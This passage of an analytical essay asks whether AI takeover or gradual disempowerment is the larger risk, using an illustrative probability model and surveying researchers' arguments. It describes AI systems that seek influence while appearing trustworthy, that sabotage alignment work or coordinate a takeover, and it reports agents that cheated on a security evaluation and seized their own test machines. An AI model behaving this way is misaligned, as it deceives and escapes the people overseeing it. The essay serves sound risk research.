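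Coming first is also different from being more likely. Someone could be sure that an AI takeover, if it happened, would come long before gradual disempowerment could finish, and still consider takeover less likely because they think AI systems probably won't attempt one.

### A small model

Some arithmetic makes it easier to see how much speed matters. The model below is only an illustration, with invented inputs, and should not be read as a forecast. It has four inputs:

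- a is the chance that AI systems do not seek to take over, whether because they are aligned or because their flaws do not lead to power-seeking.
- h is the yearly rate of successful takeover if they do seek it.
- L is the number of years that gradual disempowerment needs.
- g is the chance that gradual disempowerment finishes if nothing interrupts it.

The rate h is a constant risk of takeover, so the chance of getting through L years without one is e^(−hL). With h = 0.05, the risk in any one year is just under 5%, and the chance of getting through ten years without a takeover is e^(−0.5), or about 61%.

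Gradual disempowerment can finish first in two kinds of future. Either AI systems never seek to take over, or they do seek it but have not succeeded by the time L years have passed. In both, the process finishes with probability g. So the probability that gradual disempowerment comes first is

g(a + (1 − a)e^(−hL)).

Takeover comes first if AI systems seek it and succeed within L years, which has probability

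(1 − a)(1 − e^(−hL)).

The first case uses g = 0.3, a = 0.5 and L = 10, with h = 0.05 for a slow takeoff. Out of 1,000 imagined futures, AI systems never seek to take over in 500, and gradual disempowerment finishes in 150 of those. AI systems do seek to take over in the other 500, and they succeed within ten years in about 197. Gradual disempowerment finishes in 91 of the 303 that are left. In total, gradual disempowerment finishes in 241 futures, takeover succeeds in 197, and neither has happened in the remaining 562.

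Raising h to 1, with everything else unchanged, represents a fast takeoff. AI systems that seek to take over now have a 63% chance of success within the first year and a 95% chance within three. Nearly all of the 500 futures with power-seeking AI end in takeover long before the ten years are up. Gradual disempowerment finishes only in the 150 futures where AI systems did not seek control. Takeover therefore ranks first, as the argument predicts.

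| Case | a | h | L | Gradual disempowerment first | Takeover first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 years | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Fast takeoff | 0.5 | 1 | 10 years | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Fast takeoff, fast disempowerment | 0.5 | 1 | 6 months | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Fast takeoff, power-seeking unlikely | 0.9 | 1 | 10 years | 0.27 | 0.10 |

In the third row, gradual disempowerment needs only six months, and the result is the same as in the slow takeoff because h and L enter the formulas only as a product. Takeover and gradual disempowerment have both become 20 times faster, so that product is unchanged. A fast takeoff changes the ranking only to the extent that it speeds up takeover more than disempowerment.

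Gradual disempowerment would have to speed up a great deal to keep pace, though. With h = 1, the two dangers are equally likely when L is about seven and a half months. If L fell from ten years to two, a remarkable acceleration for a process that involves elections, tax systems and culture, takeover would still lead by 0.43 to 0.17.

The last row goes against the argument in a different way. Takeover is as fast as before, and gradual disempowerment takes the full ten years. Takeover almost always comes first in the futures where AI systems seek control, but those are only a tenth of all futures, so gradual disempowerment is nearly three times as likely overall.

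In the model, the probability of takeover cannot exceed 1 − a, however fast takeover becomes, and the probability of gradual disempowerment cannot fall below g × a. Gradual disempowerment therefore stays ahead at any speed if a is greater than 1/(1 + g). With g = 0.3, this threshold is about 0.77, so someone who puts the chance of power-seeking AI below 23% could rank the two without knowing the takeoff speed. If gradual disempowerment had only a 10% chance of finishing if uninterrupted (g = 0.1), the threshold would rise to 0.91, and takeover would narrowly lead in the last row, by 0.10 to 0.09.

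One participant in the online discussion gave estimates that fit this pattern: about 40% for something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy, 20% for AI systems that scheme against their developers, and 10% for a direct takeover once developers have taken precautions. In the model, these correspond to a = 0.8 and g of about 0.44. Even if every scheming system succeeded, takeover would reach only 20%, and gradual disempowerment would still be about 36%. However, the participant's 40% also includes humans using AI to concentrate power, which isn't gradual disempowerment in the strict sense. If only a third of the 40% were strictly gradual disempowerment, faster takeover could reverse the ranking.

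### Where the model is too simple

The model's most important simplification is that it stops counting after L years, and the slow-takeoff result depends on that cutoff. In the slow case, about 212 of the 1,000 futures reach year L with power-seeking AI that has not yet succeeded and a society that has not been through gradual disempowerment. If AI systems keep trying at the same rate, takeover becomes more common than gradual disempowerment within another five years. The third case is just as sensitive to the cutoff, since with h = 1 takeover catches up in only about three more months. The last case, where power-seeking is unlikely, keeps its ranking wherever the counting stops, because the probability of takeover can never exceed 0.10. Gradual disempowerment might also get another chance to happen after year L, which would make it harder for takeover to catch up.

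The model also treats a as independent of speed. A fast takeoff might leave developers too little time to notice and correct misalignment, which would make power-seeking AI more likely. Suppose takeover and disempowerment both become 20 times faster, as in the third case, but a falls from 0.5 to 0.3. Takeover then leads by 0.28 to 0.22, even though the relative speed of the two processes hasn't changed. So a faster takeoff can reverse the ranking by making misalignment more likely, as well as by speeding up takeover more than disempowerment.

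Another doubtful assumption is that gradual disempowerment is equally likely to finish whether AI systems are aligned or merely uninterested in power. When an 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Duvenaud to imagine big breakthroughs in alignment around 2028, he held to the paper's claim that humans could still lose control. His critics in the online discussion replied that shareholders and officials with aligned AI would ask it for advice, and would act if it warned them that they were about to lose power.

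Duvenaud thinks the disagreement depends on whether collective action problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and he is not certain which. His example is a group of small states in an arms race, each represented by an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also compete to make binding threats first, and the less sophisticated ones might refuse any complicated deal for fear that it would eventually cost their side its power.

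If the critics are right, g should be much lower when AI is aligned. Suppose g is 0.1 for aligned systems and 0.5 for misaligned systems that do not seek power. Suppose also that, in the last case, with a = 0.9, the probability of aligned AI is 0.8 and that of misaligned AI that does not seek power is 0.1. The probability of gradual disempowerment then falls from 0.27 to 0.13, and its lead over takeover almost disappears. Someone optimistic about alignment therefore has less reason to worry about takeover, and may also have less reason to worry about gradual disempowerment.

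A constant yearly rate of takeover is unrealistic too. The rate would be near zero while AI systems were too weak to take over, and might then jump within weeks as they improved. An AI that expected to win later would also have a reason to wait, so in a slow takeoff the danger might build up unseen for years. A rate of 5% a year does not capture this. If gradual disempowerment makes takeover easier, as Duvenaud's co-author suggested, the rate would also climb as people gave up more of their influence. Gradual disempowerment would then be a partial cause of some of the takeovers that the model counts as interrupting it.

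Finally, the model leaves out people who use AI to seize power. Duvenaud conceded that the paper perhaps should have included them. A general who used loyal AI systems to stage a coup would end gradual disempowerment just as a misaligned AI's takeover would, and might also be able to stage the coup in a fast takeoff. Adding that possibility would lower the chances of both dangers in the table.

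## Whether gradual disempowerment needs a slow takeoff

The argument for ranking takeover first depends heavily on its first premise, that gradual disempowerment takes years. If AI could push people out of the economy and the state within months, a fast takeoff would speed up both dangers and might not change their order.

The usual argument for the premise is that organisations change slowly. A hospital that wants AI to make its diagnoses has to connect the software to patient records, settle who is liable for mistakes and win over its doctors. Better software doesn't speed up the legal work or the doctors' acceptance. Some steps also have to happen in order. In the imaginary country whose citizens lose their influence to AI, income tax revenue falls only after wages fall, and the government can ignore its citizens only once it has another source of revenue.

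Some accounts of disempowerment take a slow takeoff for granted. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, disputed the view that owning the capital would keep humans in charge during a slow takeoff. He compared human owners to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years it was a minor force, in many countries without violence. The new wealth came from factories and railways, which landowners understood poorly, and most of it went to new firms. Millidge expected AI-run businesses to displace human investors in the same way over many decades or even centuries, depending on how slow the takeoff was and how much shortages of energy and computing power held AI back. He thought people would keep their political power longer than their economic power.

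His timetable is long, but the process he describes would go faster if the economy grew faster. He argued that unless existing owners capture all of the new wealth, their share shrinks with each round of growth. Suppose that each time the economy doubles, a fifth of the growth in human-owned wealth goes to businesses that AI systems own. The human share then falls by a tenth per doubling, and drops below half after seven doublings. At today's growth of about 3% a year, that would take roughly 165 years. If output doubled every four years it would take 28 years, and if it doubled every year it would take seven.

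The numbers are invented, and the leak is open to dispute. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds no reason competition would push people to let AI systems own capital, since an investor could let an AI make as much money as possible without supervision and still keep the profits. A co-author of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues replied that people would struggle to spread their investments across an economy changing so radically, and cited Millidge's essay on that point.

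In Millidge's version, the speed of disempowerment depends on economic growth. A takeoff that happened mostly inside AI laboratories could be over before the economy had doubled once. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this combination of rapid capability gains and slow diffusion, which some researchers find particularly worrying because outsiders would see little of the progress until companies decided to deploy it. Researchers who expect a gradual takeoff generally think capability and adoption will move closely together, while those who expect a rapid one think capability could advance faster than adoption. The first premise is most likely to hold if capability does outpace adoption.

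Other accounts assume less about takeoff speed. Jedlička finds that the gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and a fast takeoff would satisfy that assumption too.

### A few years might be enough

thezvi says that "gradual" works here much as "slow" does in "slow takeoff". The process is gradual only by comparison with the standard story of a sudden takeover, and might not take many years. He cites Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, who suggested five to ten years, and adds that people could pass the point of no return even sooner.

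In remarks quoted by thezvi, the AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as Davidad, put an irrecoverable loss of control at one to five years away, through economic competition, "psychological parasitism" or both, and human extinction at 10 to 20 years away. The gap comes from the difficulty of robotics, because AI systems might still need human manual labor for a decade after humans had lost any realistic way to change course.

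Which of these dates matters depends on what the ranking is about. Suppose people pass the point of no return in year four of a process that would end in extinction in year 15, and an AI capable of takeover appears in year six and seizes power. Takeover came first if the ranking compares when each process would finish, but gradual disempowerment came first if it compares when humans lost control, because the AI took power from institutions that people no longer steered. The second reading fits gradual disempowerment better, since Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with the loss of influence as well as with what happens afterwards. It also shortens L, the time that gradual disempowerment needs in the small model of the two dangers.

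Nobody knows how to recognise the point of no return. thezvi allows that humanity may already have passed it, because there may be no way out that people would plausibly be willing to take now that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released its r1 model for anyone to download. If the point could pass unnoticed, a forecast of one to five years is hard to check. None of these forecasts comes with a calculation, either. The forecasts do show that informed people expect the process to take years rather than generations, but they are weak evidence for any particular number.

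Even a process that takes one to five years is far too slow to keep up with a three-month takeoff, but it would be quick enough for the three-year takeoffs that many forecasters have in mind.

### Competition at machine speed

The best reason to think the process could be even faster is that firms and governments might not have time to hesitate. In the online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, one participant argued that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, waiting hours or weeks for people to hold a real one will be "organizational suicide". The participant expected decision-makers who worried about losing control to struggle to keep their positions, while those who felt powerful as they handed over more and more decisions would rise.

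*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the companies that build AI, and explains why the pressure would grow as automation spreads. Research can go only as fast as its slowest stage, so once AI does most of the work, the remaining human steps limit the speed. If a project takes 100 hours of human work and AI does its share almost instantly, automating 50 hours makes the project twice as fast. Automating another 40 makes it ten times as fast as it was at the start. People might spend nine of the last ten hours checking results and deciding what to do next, and automating those too makes the project a hundred times as fast. Companies have the most reason to keep humans doing that work, but keeping humans there also slows them down most.

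The same arithmetic doesn't apply everywhere. It assumes that human checks only add delay, but a laboratory that stops checking may lose more time to mistakes than it saves. It also assumes competition on speed. Two AI companies may be racing to finish the next model, but a tax office has no rival to beat at assessing returns, and patients don't usually choose a hospital because its board meets quickly. Competition could remove people from AI research, finance and cyber defence within months while leaving schools and courts much as they were.

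Keeping a human in the process might not help much. thezvi asks what oversight is worth if the overseers know they don't understand what is happening and that their employer will probably replace them for arguing with the AI or slowing it down. Even if a law required a human signature on every decision, the person signing could lose all influence by the end of the first week.

The "intelligence curse" is the idea that governments and companies stop investing in people once AI supplies their income. A critic of an essay series on the idea objected that economic pressure works too slowly to be the main danger, and thought humans were much more likely to lose control through an AI-enabled coup, propaganda or lobbying. The reply gave three reasons why economic pressure can still act quickly. Faster change tests organisations more often. Crises force through changes that had been building for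 years, as the world wars did when states suddenly reorganised around industry. And leaders who can see where competition is heading may change course before it forces them to.

These are reasonable points, but the critic replied that all three apply at least as well to coups and propaganda. A chaotic takeoff that pushed ministries into automating their work would also give a general, and presumably an AI that wants control, more chances to seize power. In the small model, gradual disempowerment keeps its place in the ranking only if it speeds up about as much as takeover does, and nobody in this exchange showed that it would.

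### Handing over a few decisions early

Disempowerment might also need much less adoption than the first premise implies. People could lose control by delegating to AI in a few of the places that matter most, while the rest of the economy still ran on human work.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* divides what AI companies might delegate to AI agents into three parts. Agents can carry out the research, for instance by writing code, filtering training data and supplying the reward signal that shapes a new model. They can review each other's work, including by monitoring for harmful behaviour and checking quality. They can also make decisions, such as which direction research should take and whether a project should go ahead. The paper argues that the handoff is already progressing rapidly and will accelerate. However, the public data on agents reviewing each other mainly concern monitoring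 for harmful behaviour, so outsiders have little evidence of how well agents check quality.

Most accounts of a fast takeoff rely on AI doing the research that improves AI. That can't happen at full speed until at least one company has handed over most of its research to AI, and probably the checking too. A fast takeoff would therefore begin with people losing influence over one of the most consequential industries in the world. This counts against the claim that a fast takeoff leaves no time for people to hand over control.

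An AI company automating its laboratory may not count as gradual disempowerment. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people lose influence because nobody needs them any more. In this case the government would still need taxpayers, the army would still need soldiers, and the company would still need electricity and chips made by people elsewhere. Politicians could order the company to stop, and it would have to comply. If its AI had its own goals and used its position to evade human control, automating the laboratory would have been the first stage of an AI takeover. If the AI instead obeyed the company's leaders and they used it to dominate everyone else, humans would have seized power.

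The remaining possibility is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues have in mind. The AI obeys, no one in the company is trying to seize power, and each new model is so useful that neither the company nor the government dares to pause. After a year, nobody can evaluate the research programme, and its products run the banks and the power grid. Society has then lost control without anyone seizing power, in far less time than it takes to replace a workforce. This counts as gradual disempowerment only because the products have spread beyond the laboratory. Early delegation can greatly shorten gradual disempowerment, but some adoption is still needed.

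On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned on X that superintelligence "is arriving" and that AI could speed up nearly every field beyond what people can understand or monitor. According to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, he added that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." A mathematician at the rival company Anthropic had just claimed a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's AI model Claude. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reports that other mathematicians were still checking the proof.

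"Handover" suggests people giving control away, but Wang doesn't separate that from AI taking it. He also finds it hard to imagine humans keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", in which AI keeps building better AI without limits, or over a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people in every field. These concerns are also consistent with a fear of takeover, so his post is more useful as evidence that someone running an AI laboratory thinks fast progress makes a handover more likely, contrary to the assumption that a fast takeoff makes it irrelevant.

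Wang thinks that AI is already intelligent enough to surpass humans in every field, and that the remaining gaps are domain-specific know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. This detail supports the sceptics, because obstacles like these slow adoption. Wang evidently expects companies to overcome them, but he gives no date.

In a follow-up post, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), Wang said the path was not inevitable. He pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called for all AI companies to devote most of their computing power to serving customers rather than to recursive self-improvement. That might slow the takeoff and leave more time to prevent a takeover, but it would also put AI to work in more firms and homes sooner, which could hasten gradual disempowerment. The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian, quoted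 by Common Dreams, broadly agreed with the warning but complained that Wang neither says Meta will slow down nor hints at the alternative he has in mind.

### A fast takeoff in which AI does as it is told

The argument for ranking takeover first does not apply to a fast takeoff in which no AI tries to take over, which has probability a in the small model. This matters a good deal to anyone optimistic about alignment, because gradual disempowerment could take ten years and still happen if no takeover interrupts it.

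thezvi calls the problem "Phase 2". In Phase 1, people have to align AI and avoid catastrophic misuse. If they succeed, they still have to find a way to keep control in a world where AI outperforms them at nearly everything. He thinks they will fail by default, even if everyone has a superintelligence that obeys only its user. A company that wants profit does best by telling its AI to make money and setting it free, and one that insists on approving each step loses to it. No AI has to rebel or collude with another for humans to end up deciding nothing. To prevent this, people would have to agree to restrict how everyone uses AI, which he considers far harder than agreeing to stop developing it.

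Doubts raised by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, prompted Duvenaud's concession about speed. Greenblatt thinks that some humans would keep power if developers solved single-single alignment, meaning that an AI system reliably does what one person or organisation wants, and if aligned systems cost little more than misaligned ones. He argued that shareholders and officials would ask aligned AI for advice and heed a warning that they were about to lose power. In his view, selfishness would be enough to make them do this, even if people didn't cooperate.

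Greenblatt does not object to letting AI run organisations. He is concerned with who gets to spend the profits. He accepts that most people might lose their jobs, that power among humans might become extremely unequal and that many people might die in conflicts along the way. He argues only that humans as a whole would not lose control.

Greenblatt and another participant tested the disagreement on an example of two groups competing for power. Group A lets its AI do whatever makes the group strongest. Group B tells its AI to make the group as strong as possible while keeping its members in charge. The other participant assumed that only the stronger group survives the week, and concluded that A would win and its humans would lose power. Greenblatt asked why both couldn't survive, and whether keeping its members in charge would set B back once or keep setting it back forever.

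Some invented numbers show why it matters whether a loss is one-time or recurring. If the two groups start out equal and B permanently loses a tenth of its strength on the first day, it keeps about 47% of their combined power however long the contest lasts. If B instead falls 1% further behind every week, it has about 37% after a year and 7% after five. Greenblatt believes that accepting a one-time loss would do much to keep people in control. thezvi has to assume that staying in charge keeps putting them further behind for as long as AI keeps improving. Nobody has measured either effect, and the answer might differ between a bank, where an AI could easily explain each month's results to the owners, and a war, where an hour's explanation could lose a battle.

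Greenblatt also has to assume that AI systems serve people rather than institutions. Participants who defended the paper doubted this. One imagined an official asking a helpful AI about the government's direction. The AI politely confirms that the country is on a path to disempowerment and needs drastic reform, but says it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the government, and offers some mental health tips. Such an AI would be serving the institution rather than the official. In a reply to *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, one of the paper's co-authors argued that government AI would have to serve either the state in general, leaving humans to rubber-stamp its decisions, or particular people such as the president, which would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship.

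The co-author's analogy was the British crown. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no real say over how much they collect or how it is spent. Another participant objected that kings didn't lose their powers smoothly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later monarchs gave way because they had seen what happened to those who didn't. On that reading, the AI equivalent would involve a few violent seizures of power, which is much closer to takeover. The history also took centuries, so it is weak evidence about whether people at the top could lose real power in a few years.

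Takeoff speed affects this dispute in ways that don't all favour one side. Officials in a fast takeoff would have less time to ask their AI for advice and act on it, but the advice would be better. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes an argument that could weaken thezvi's case. Gradual disempowerment needs AI to remain somewhat unreliable, or at least not fully on people's side, for years. In a fast takeoff, companies could set millions of superintelligent systems, each thinking more than 100 times faster than a person, to work on fixing this. Either the systems would succeed, making gradual disempowerment less likely, or they would sabotage the work to gain power, making takeover the danger. The post estimates that disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

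That conclusion relies on someone wanting the problem fixed. The same post also considers the opposite case, and reports that it was more convincing than expected. Companies might sell AI that flatters its users and plays down long-term risks, because customers prefer it, and then come to believe their own marketing. Rival states might fail to reach a deal because neither could verify the other's AI without exposing its own secrets. thezvi likes the idea of asking an aligned superintelligence how to prevent disempowerment, but warns that the advice may come too late if people have already taken irreversible steps, such as releasing powerful models to everyone.

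### If one actor gets far ahead

A fast takeoff could also end the race by putting one company or government so far ahead that it had no rivals to keep up with. The leader could then hold meetings, check its AI's work and keep people in their jobs, and the pressure that thezvi describes would mostly disappear. The defence of the intelligence curse against the charge of slowness concedes this, but warns that a dominant actor with bad goals would itself be an enormous danger.

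The view assumes that the leader's advantage lasts and that no rival steals its models. It also assumes that competition is the whole problem, but much of the account by Kulveit and colleagues is about institutions no longer needing people. A government with no rivals and an automated economy would have even less reason to look after its citizens than one competing for investment and allies. Its leaders might treat them well anyway, but the citizens could not force them to. This would be a concentration of power among humans as long as the leaders stayed in control, and they might not. In Duvenaud's example, a government's factions fight over the instructions given to its AI. Countries also fail to cooperate in that example, but the factions could fight without any foreign rival.

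## Whether a slow takeoff makes gradual disempowerment the larger risk

Even if a fast takeoff makes takeover the larger risk, it doesn't follow that a slow takeoff makes gradual disempowerment the larger risk. A takeoff lasting ten or twenty years gives people time to hand over the economy and the state, but it also gives misaligned AI systems time to gain strength. In the small model, gradual disempowerment was only slightly the larger risk after ten years of slow takeoff, and takeover would have caught up within another five.

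### A whimper and a bang

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how things might go wrong if AI came into wide use over several years and nobody had solved intent alignment, the problem of building systems that try to do what people want.

He begins by distinguishing goals that people can measure quickly from goals that they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test different messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob work out whether Alice deserves his vote is harder, because no quick test shows whether he chose well. Machine learning tries huge numbers of strategies and keeps those that score well, so it helps much more with persuading Bob than with advising him.

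Christiano expects society to end up running on measurable proxies for what people want, a scenario he calls "going out with a whimper". A police force told to reduce complaints ends up suppressing them and hiding its own failures. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is affecting the world. People correct the measures for a while, until the system becomes too complex for human reasoning and even the corrections depend on trial and error. There may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people really do get richer for a while. A country that tries to slow this process falls behind economically and militarily.

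The whimper looks a lot like gradual disempowerment, but it has a different cause. In Christiano's example, the police software does something its users never wanted, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think humans could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

The rest of the essay is about systems that seek influence. Developers search through many possible behaviours and keep the ones that perform well. A system that wanted influence for its own purposes would also perform well, because that is how it would come to be trusted and used. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such a system. Instrumental convergence makes the problem more likely, but developers modify systems gradually and might instil roughly the right goals before a system became sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending. Once influence-seeking systems exist, they are hard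 to remove, because giving more responsibility to systems that seem honest also rewards the ones that are good at seeming honest.

In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems at first make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs. If people are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into doing more. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, and influence-seeking systems then have more to gain from a collapse than from continuing to behave. Christiano expects the break to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures set off many more. He calls this "going out with a bang". In a quieter version, generals give an order, nothing happens, and their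 attempts to respond fail in the same way.

The essay explains how gradual disempowerment (the "whimper") could lead to a takeover (the "bang"), though people might read it as a forecast of gradual disempowerment alone.

Christiano opens by rejecting the stereotype of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers humanity, because he doubts that its power would come as a surprise. In his story the loss of control can still be sudden, but people already know the systems are powerful because those systems run much of the world. The researcher Carl Shulman complained in a comment that the essay's wording led readers to picture a future without robot armies, and cited a Vox article as an example. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the sudden loss of control, and that control of the military was a central example of the influence he had in mind.

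He also conceded that his account of the whimper was misleading about timing. He expected AI that could cause a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before technological change became extremely rapid, so humans might lose the ability to steer society only about a year before a robot takeover. He had focused on that stage because it included people's last chances to prevent disaster.

Christiano expected a fast enough takeoff to look more like the stereotype of an AI takeover, with the same basic problems arising inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. On his view, speed affects where the failure happens and how many people see it coming, but a takeover is possible at any speed.

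### Whether the systems would turn at the same time

The bang requires many AI systems to stop cooperating with people at about the same time. The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that they would. He argued that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a collapse, so they would have reason to police each other. He compared the danger to every world leader launching a coup at once. Society might not recover from that, but this doesn't make it likely.

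Wei Dai replied that something similar happened in China's Warlord Era, when many military commanders became warlords without strong coordination. He thought most leaders of rich democracies don't attempt coups today because they can't see how one would serve their values better than the power they already have. AI systems whose values conflict with everyone's might conclude that a coup would serve theirs better.

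Ngo came to think that the answer depended on how powerful the systems were. He thought it would be difficult for enough of them to coordinate against the rest if each had about as much power as a company has now, but fairly easy if each had the power of a country. A slow takeoff could help people in the early years, when power is spread thinly across many systems, but it would also leave time for some of those systems to become as powerful as a country.

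### Dependence makes a takeover easier

One of Kulveit's co-authors thinks that gradual disempowerment makes takeover more likely. Christiano had already described on the podcast AXRP (2021) how that could happen. He argued that if people build a collective system of AIs much more powerful than they are, they would have no alternative to it, and it could stop them if they tried to get rid of it. Over time they would lose the ability to undo the changes, because almost everyone who does anything in the world would be an AI that doesn't want them undone.

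In the imaginary country, a misaligned AI that wanted control of the police would have to deceive or defeat thousands of officers in the early years, but twenty years later it would only have to control the software that directs the machines.

Christiano's *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023) adds that people would also understand less. He thought the most likely dangerous scenarios were ones in which very few humans understood the most important domains. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's “dangerous moment”*, he predicted in October 2026 that people would soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and would have to rely on AI to review other AI.

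A slow takeoff gives this dependence more time to spread from laboratories to banks, courts and armies. People could also use the time to prevent it, for instance by keeping enough trained staff to run the power grid by hand. Christiano thought such an effort would have to be large and deliberate, and might be very expensive. People would also have to pay for it every year, though it would help only in an emergency that might never come.

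### Whether AI can stay partly aligned for years

Tom Davidson argues that AI systems working on alignment would either succeed or sabotage the work, and his argument applies to slow takeoffs too. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive while AI is only partly aligned, so for it to be the larger risk, partial alignment would have to last for years.

Davidson expects partial alignment to be unstable because small initial differences would grow. Systems aligned enough to make some progress on alignment would help build better-aligned successors, which would make more progress, while systems that are too misaligned would make little. Shulman made a similar point to Christiano in 2019. He thought people with fairly aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse harms such as social media feeds that manipulate users for clicks. If they had lost the power to reverse such harms,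 they would go on to lose nearly everything. He allowed for a mixed outcome in which AI systems take over the United States and China while Japan's automated army stays under human control.

Davidson considers one way partial alignment might last, in which AI systems want only a high score on the task in front of them. They would do alignment research badly, but once they had their score they would have no reason to hide how they got it, so Davidson thinks people would probably notice. People might then fix the problem, or their attempts might produce AI that seeks power on a large scale. He also grants that partial alignment might persist, or that people might solve the technical problem and then choose not to make AI truthful or loyal to human interests. He finds the idea of gradual disempowerment most useful for these cases.

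Christiano's whimper scenario suggests why partial alignment could persist. It is easier to test whether an alignment method makes a system look trustworthy than whether it makes the system trustworthy. Teams of AI systems doing research, having learned to produce high-scoring work, might therefore spend years writing impressive papers that do little to solve the problem. This could happen without sabotage, and people might not notice it as easily as Davidson expects.

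His argument is also weaker in the early years of a slow takeoff because it relies on superintelligent researchers, which would not exist for much of a twenty-year takeoff. During that time, AI might be good enough to run a tax office but not to solve a research problem that people have failed to solve. Partial alignment could last for most of that period because nothing would yet be able to end it.

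### A takeover by many agents

Christiano returned to the subject in the Hinton Lectures, three talks he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He stressed that any number for that risk would be a subjective opinion (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026).

Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, much as humans do now. Donald Trump could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the American military. The definition covers any route to that outcome, so it would include a world in which people gave AI systems most of their power over ten years and then discovered that the systems had goals of their own. Someone who ranks the two dangers by this definition will count as takeovers some futures that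 others would call gradual disempowerment.

The lectures describe a conflict between people and a very large number of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that, if progress continues as it has since 2018, billions of systems could outperform the best humans at everything in four years. Even if no single system raced ahead of the others, they could attack computer networks, manipulate people, create new weapons and take control of robots.

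His main example is a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a computer-security task cheated to get a better score. They tampered with records, attacked Hugging Face (a platform where developers share AI models), and took control of the computers running their own evaluation. In their summary of the lectures, Christiano and Wiblin describe this as following almost the same course as an attempted takeover. However, the agents didn't come to see humans as obstacles to overcome or develop an ambition to take over completely.

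The incident is good evidence that agents will seize resources nobody gave them when this helps with a narrow task. That fits Carlsmith's definition of power-seeking on a small scale, even without any grand plan. The incident is much weaker evidence about the two missing steps, which make up most of the difference between cheating on a test and overthrowing a government. Christiano described the harms from this and similar incidents as very small in scale. He worries about what more powerful systems would do if they had the same habits and had trained on a broader range of tasks.

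Christiano expects AI progress to speed up soon, so the lectures are not a forecast about slow takeoffs. He argued that AI had advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same happened in machine learning. He allowed that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but it also attracts more investment. Some of his evidence is hard to check. He said that three METR researchers reached a similar conclusion after weeks looking at Anthropic's private data, but could not publish their results.

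The part of his argument that also applies to a slow takeoff is that agents would gain access to networks, factories and government offices because companies and states found them useful. BetaKit reports that Christiano also saw risks in not using AI when rivals do, which would make it hard for any one country to hold back. Over more years, agents would gain more access. There would also be more incidents like the one in July, and people might learn from them, unless they fixed each one so neatly that none seemed alarming.

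### A smooth takeoff that still ends badly

Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon on the forum LessWrong, addresses people who expect business to continue roughly as usual, only faster, with society muddling through. He grants most of the optimists' assumptions, including that AI improves smoothly and that researchers can learn a lot by experimenting on systems near human level. He also assumes that superintelligent systems have a moderate chance of being somewhat nice, that people keep enough control over the early ones to build defences that detect and stop any system trying to improve itself out of control, and that there is an agreement to protect the Earth.

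He also assumes, less optimistically, that governments can't agree to halt AI or manage the takeoff together, and that nobody fully solves alignment before groups of powerful, partly aligned AI systems dominate the solar system.

Even so, he guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years. Some might have to upload their minds to computers, perhaps without meaningful consent. He thinks both the 80-year figure and the hopeful assumptions are very unrealistic. He is moderately confident in the argument.

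The reasoning draws on the economist Robin Hanson. Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, so sooner or later at least one lineage of them will be "grabby", meaning it tries to take as many resources as it can. For a while this does little harm, because the solar system has enough unused material for everyone to grow. Once that runs out, lineages that take more leave more copies than those that hold back, and nobody is powerful enough to stop them. Competition then eliminates kindness to slow and weak humans, because it uses resources.

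Hanson calls the present a "dream time" because wealth has grown faster than population, which lets people spend money on things that don't help them survive. Arnold thinks this is why people can be generous now, and that they would stop being generous if scarcity returned.

How soon the grabby lineages would win depends on the size of their advantage. Suppose they start with a millionth of all resources, and their share grows 10% a year relative to everyone else's. They would need about 145 years to own as much as the rest combined. Catching up in 80 years would take relative growth of about 19% a year, and catching up in ten would mean quadrupling relative to the others every year. The faster rates would seem strange to someone who expects the physical work of building mines and power stations to set the pace, but not to Arnold, who expects everything to happen hundreds or thousands of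 times faster near the limits of intelligence.

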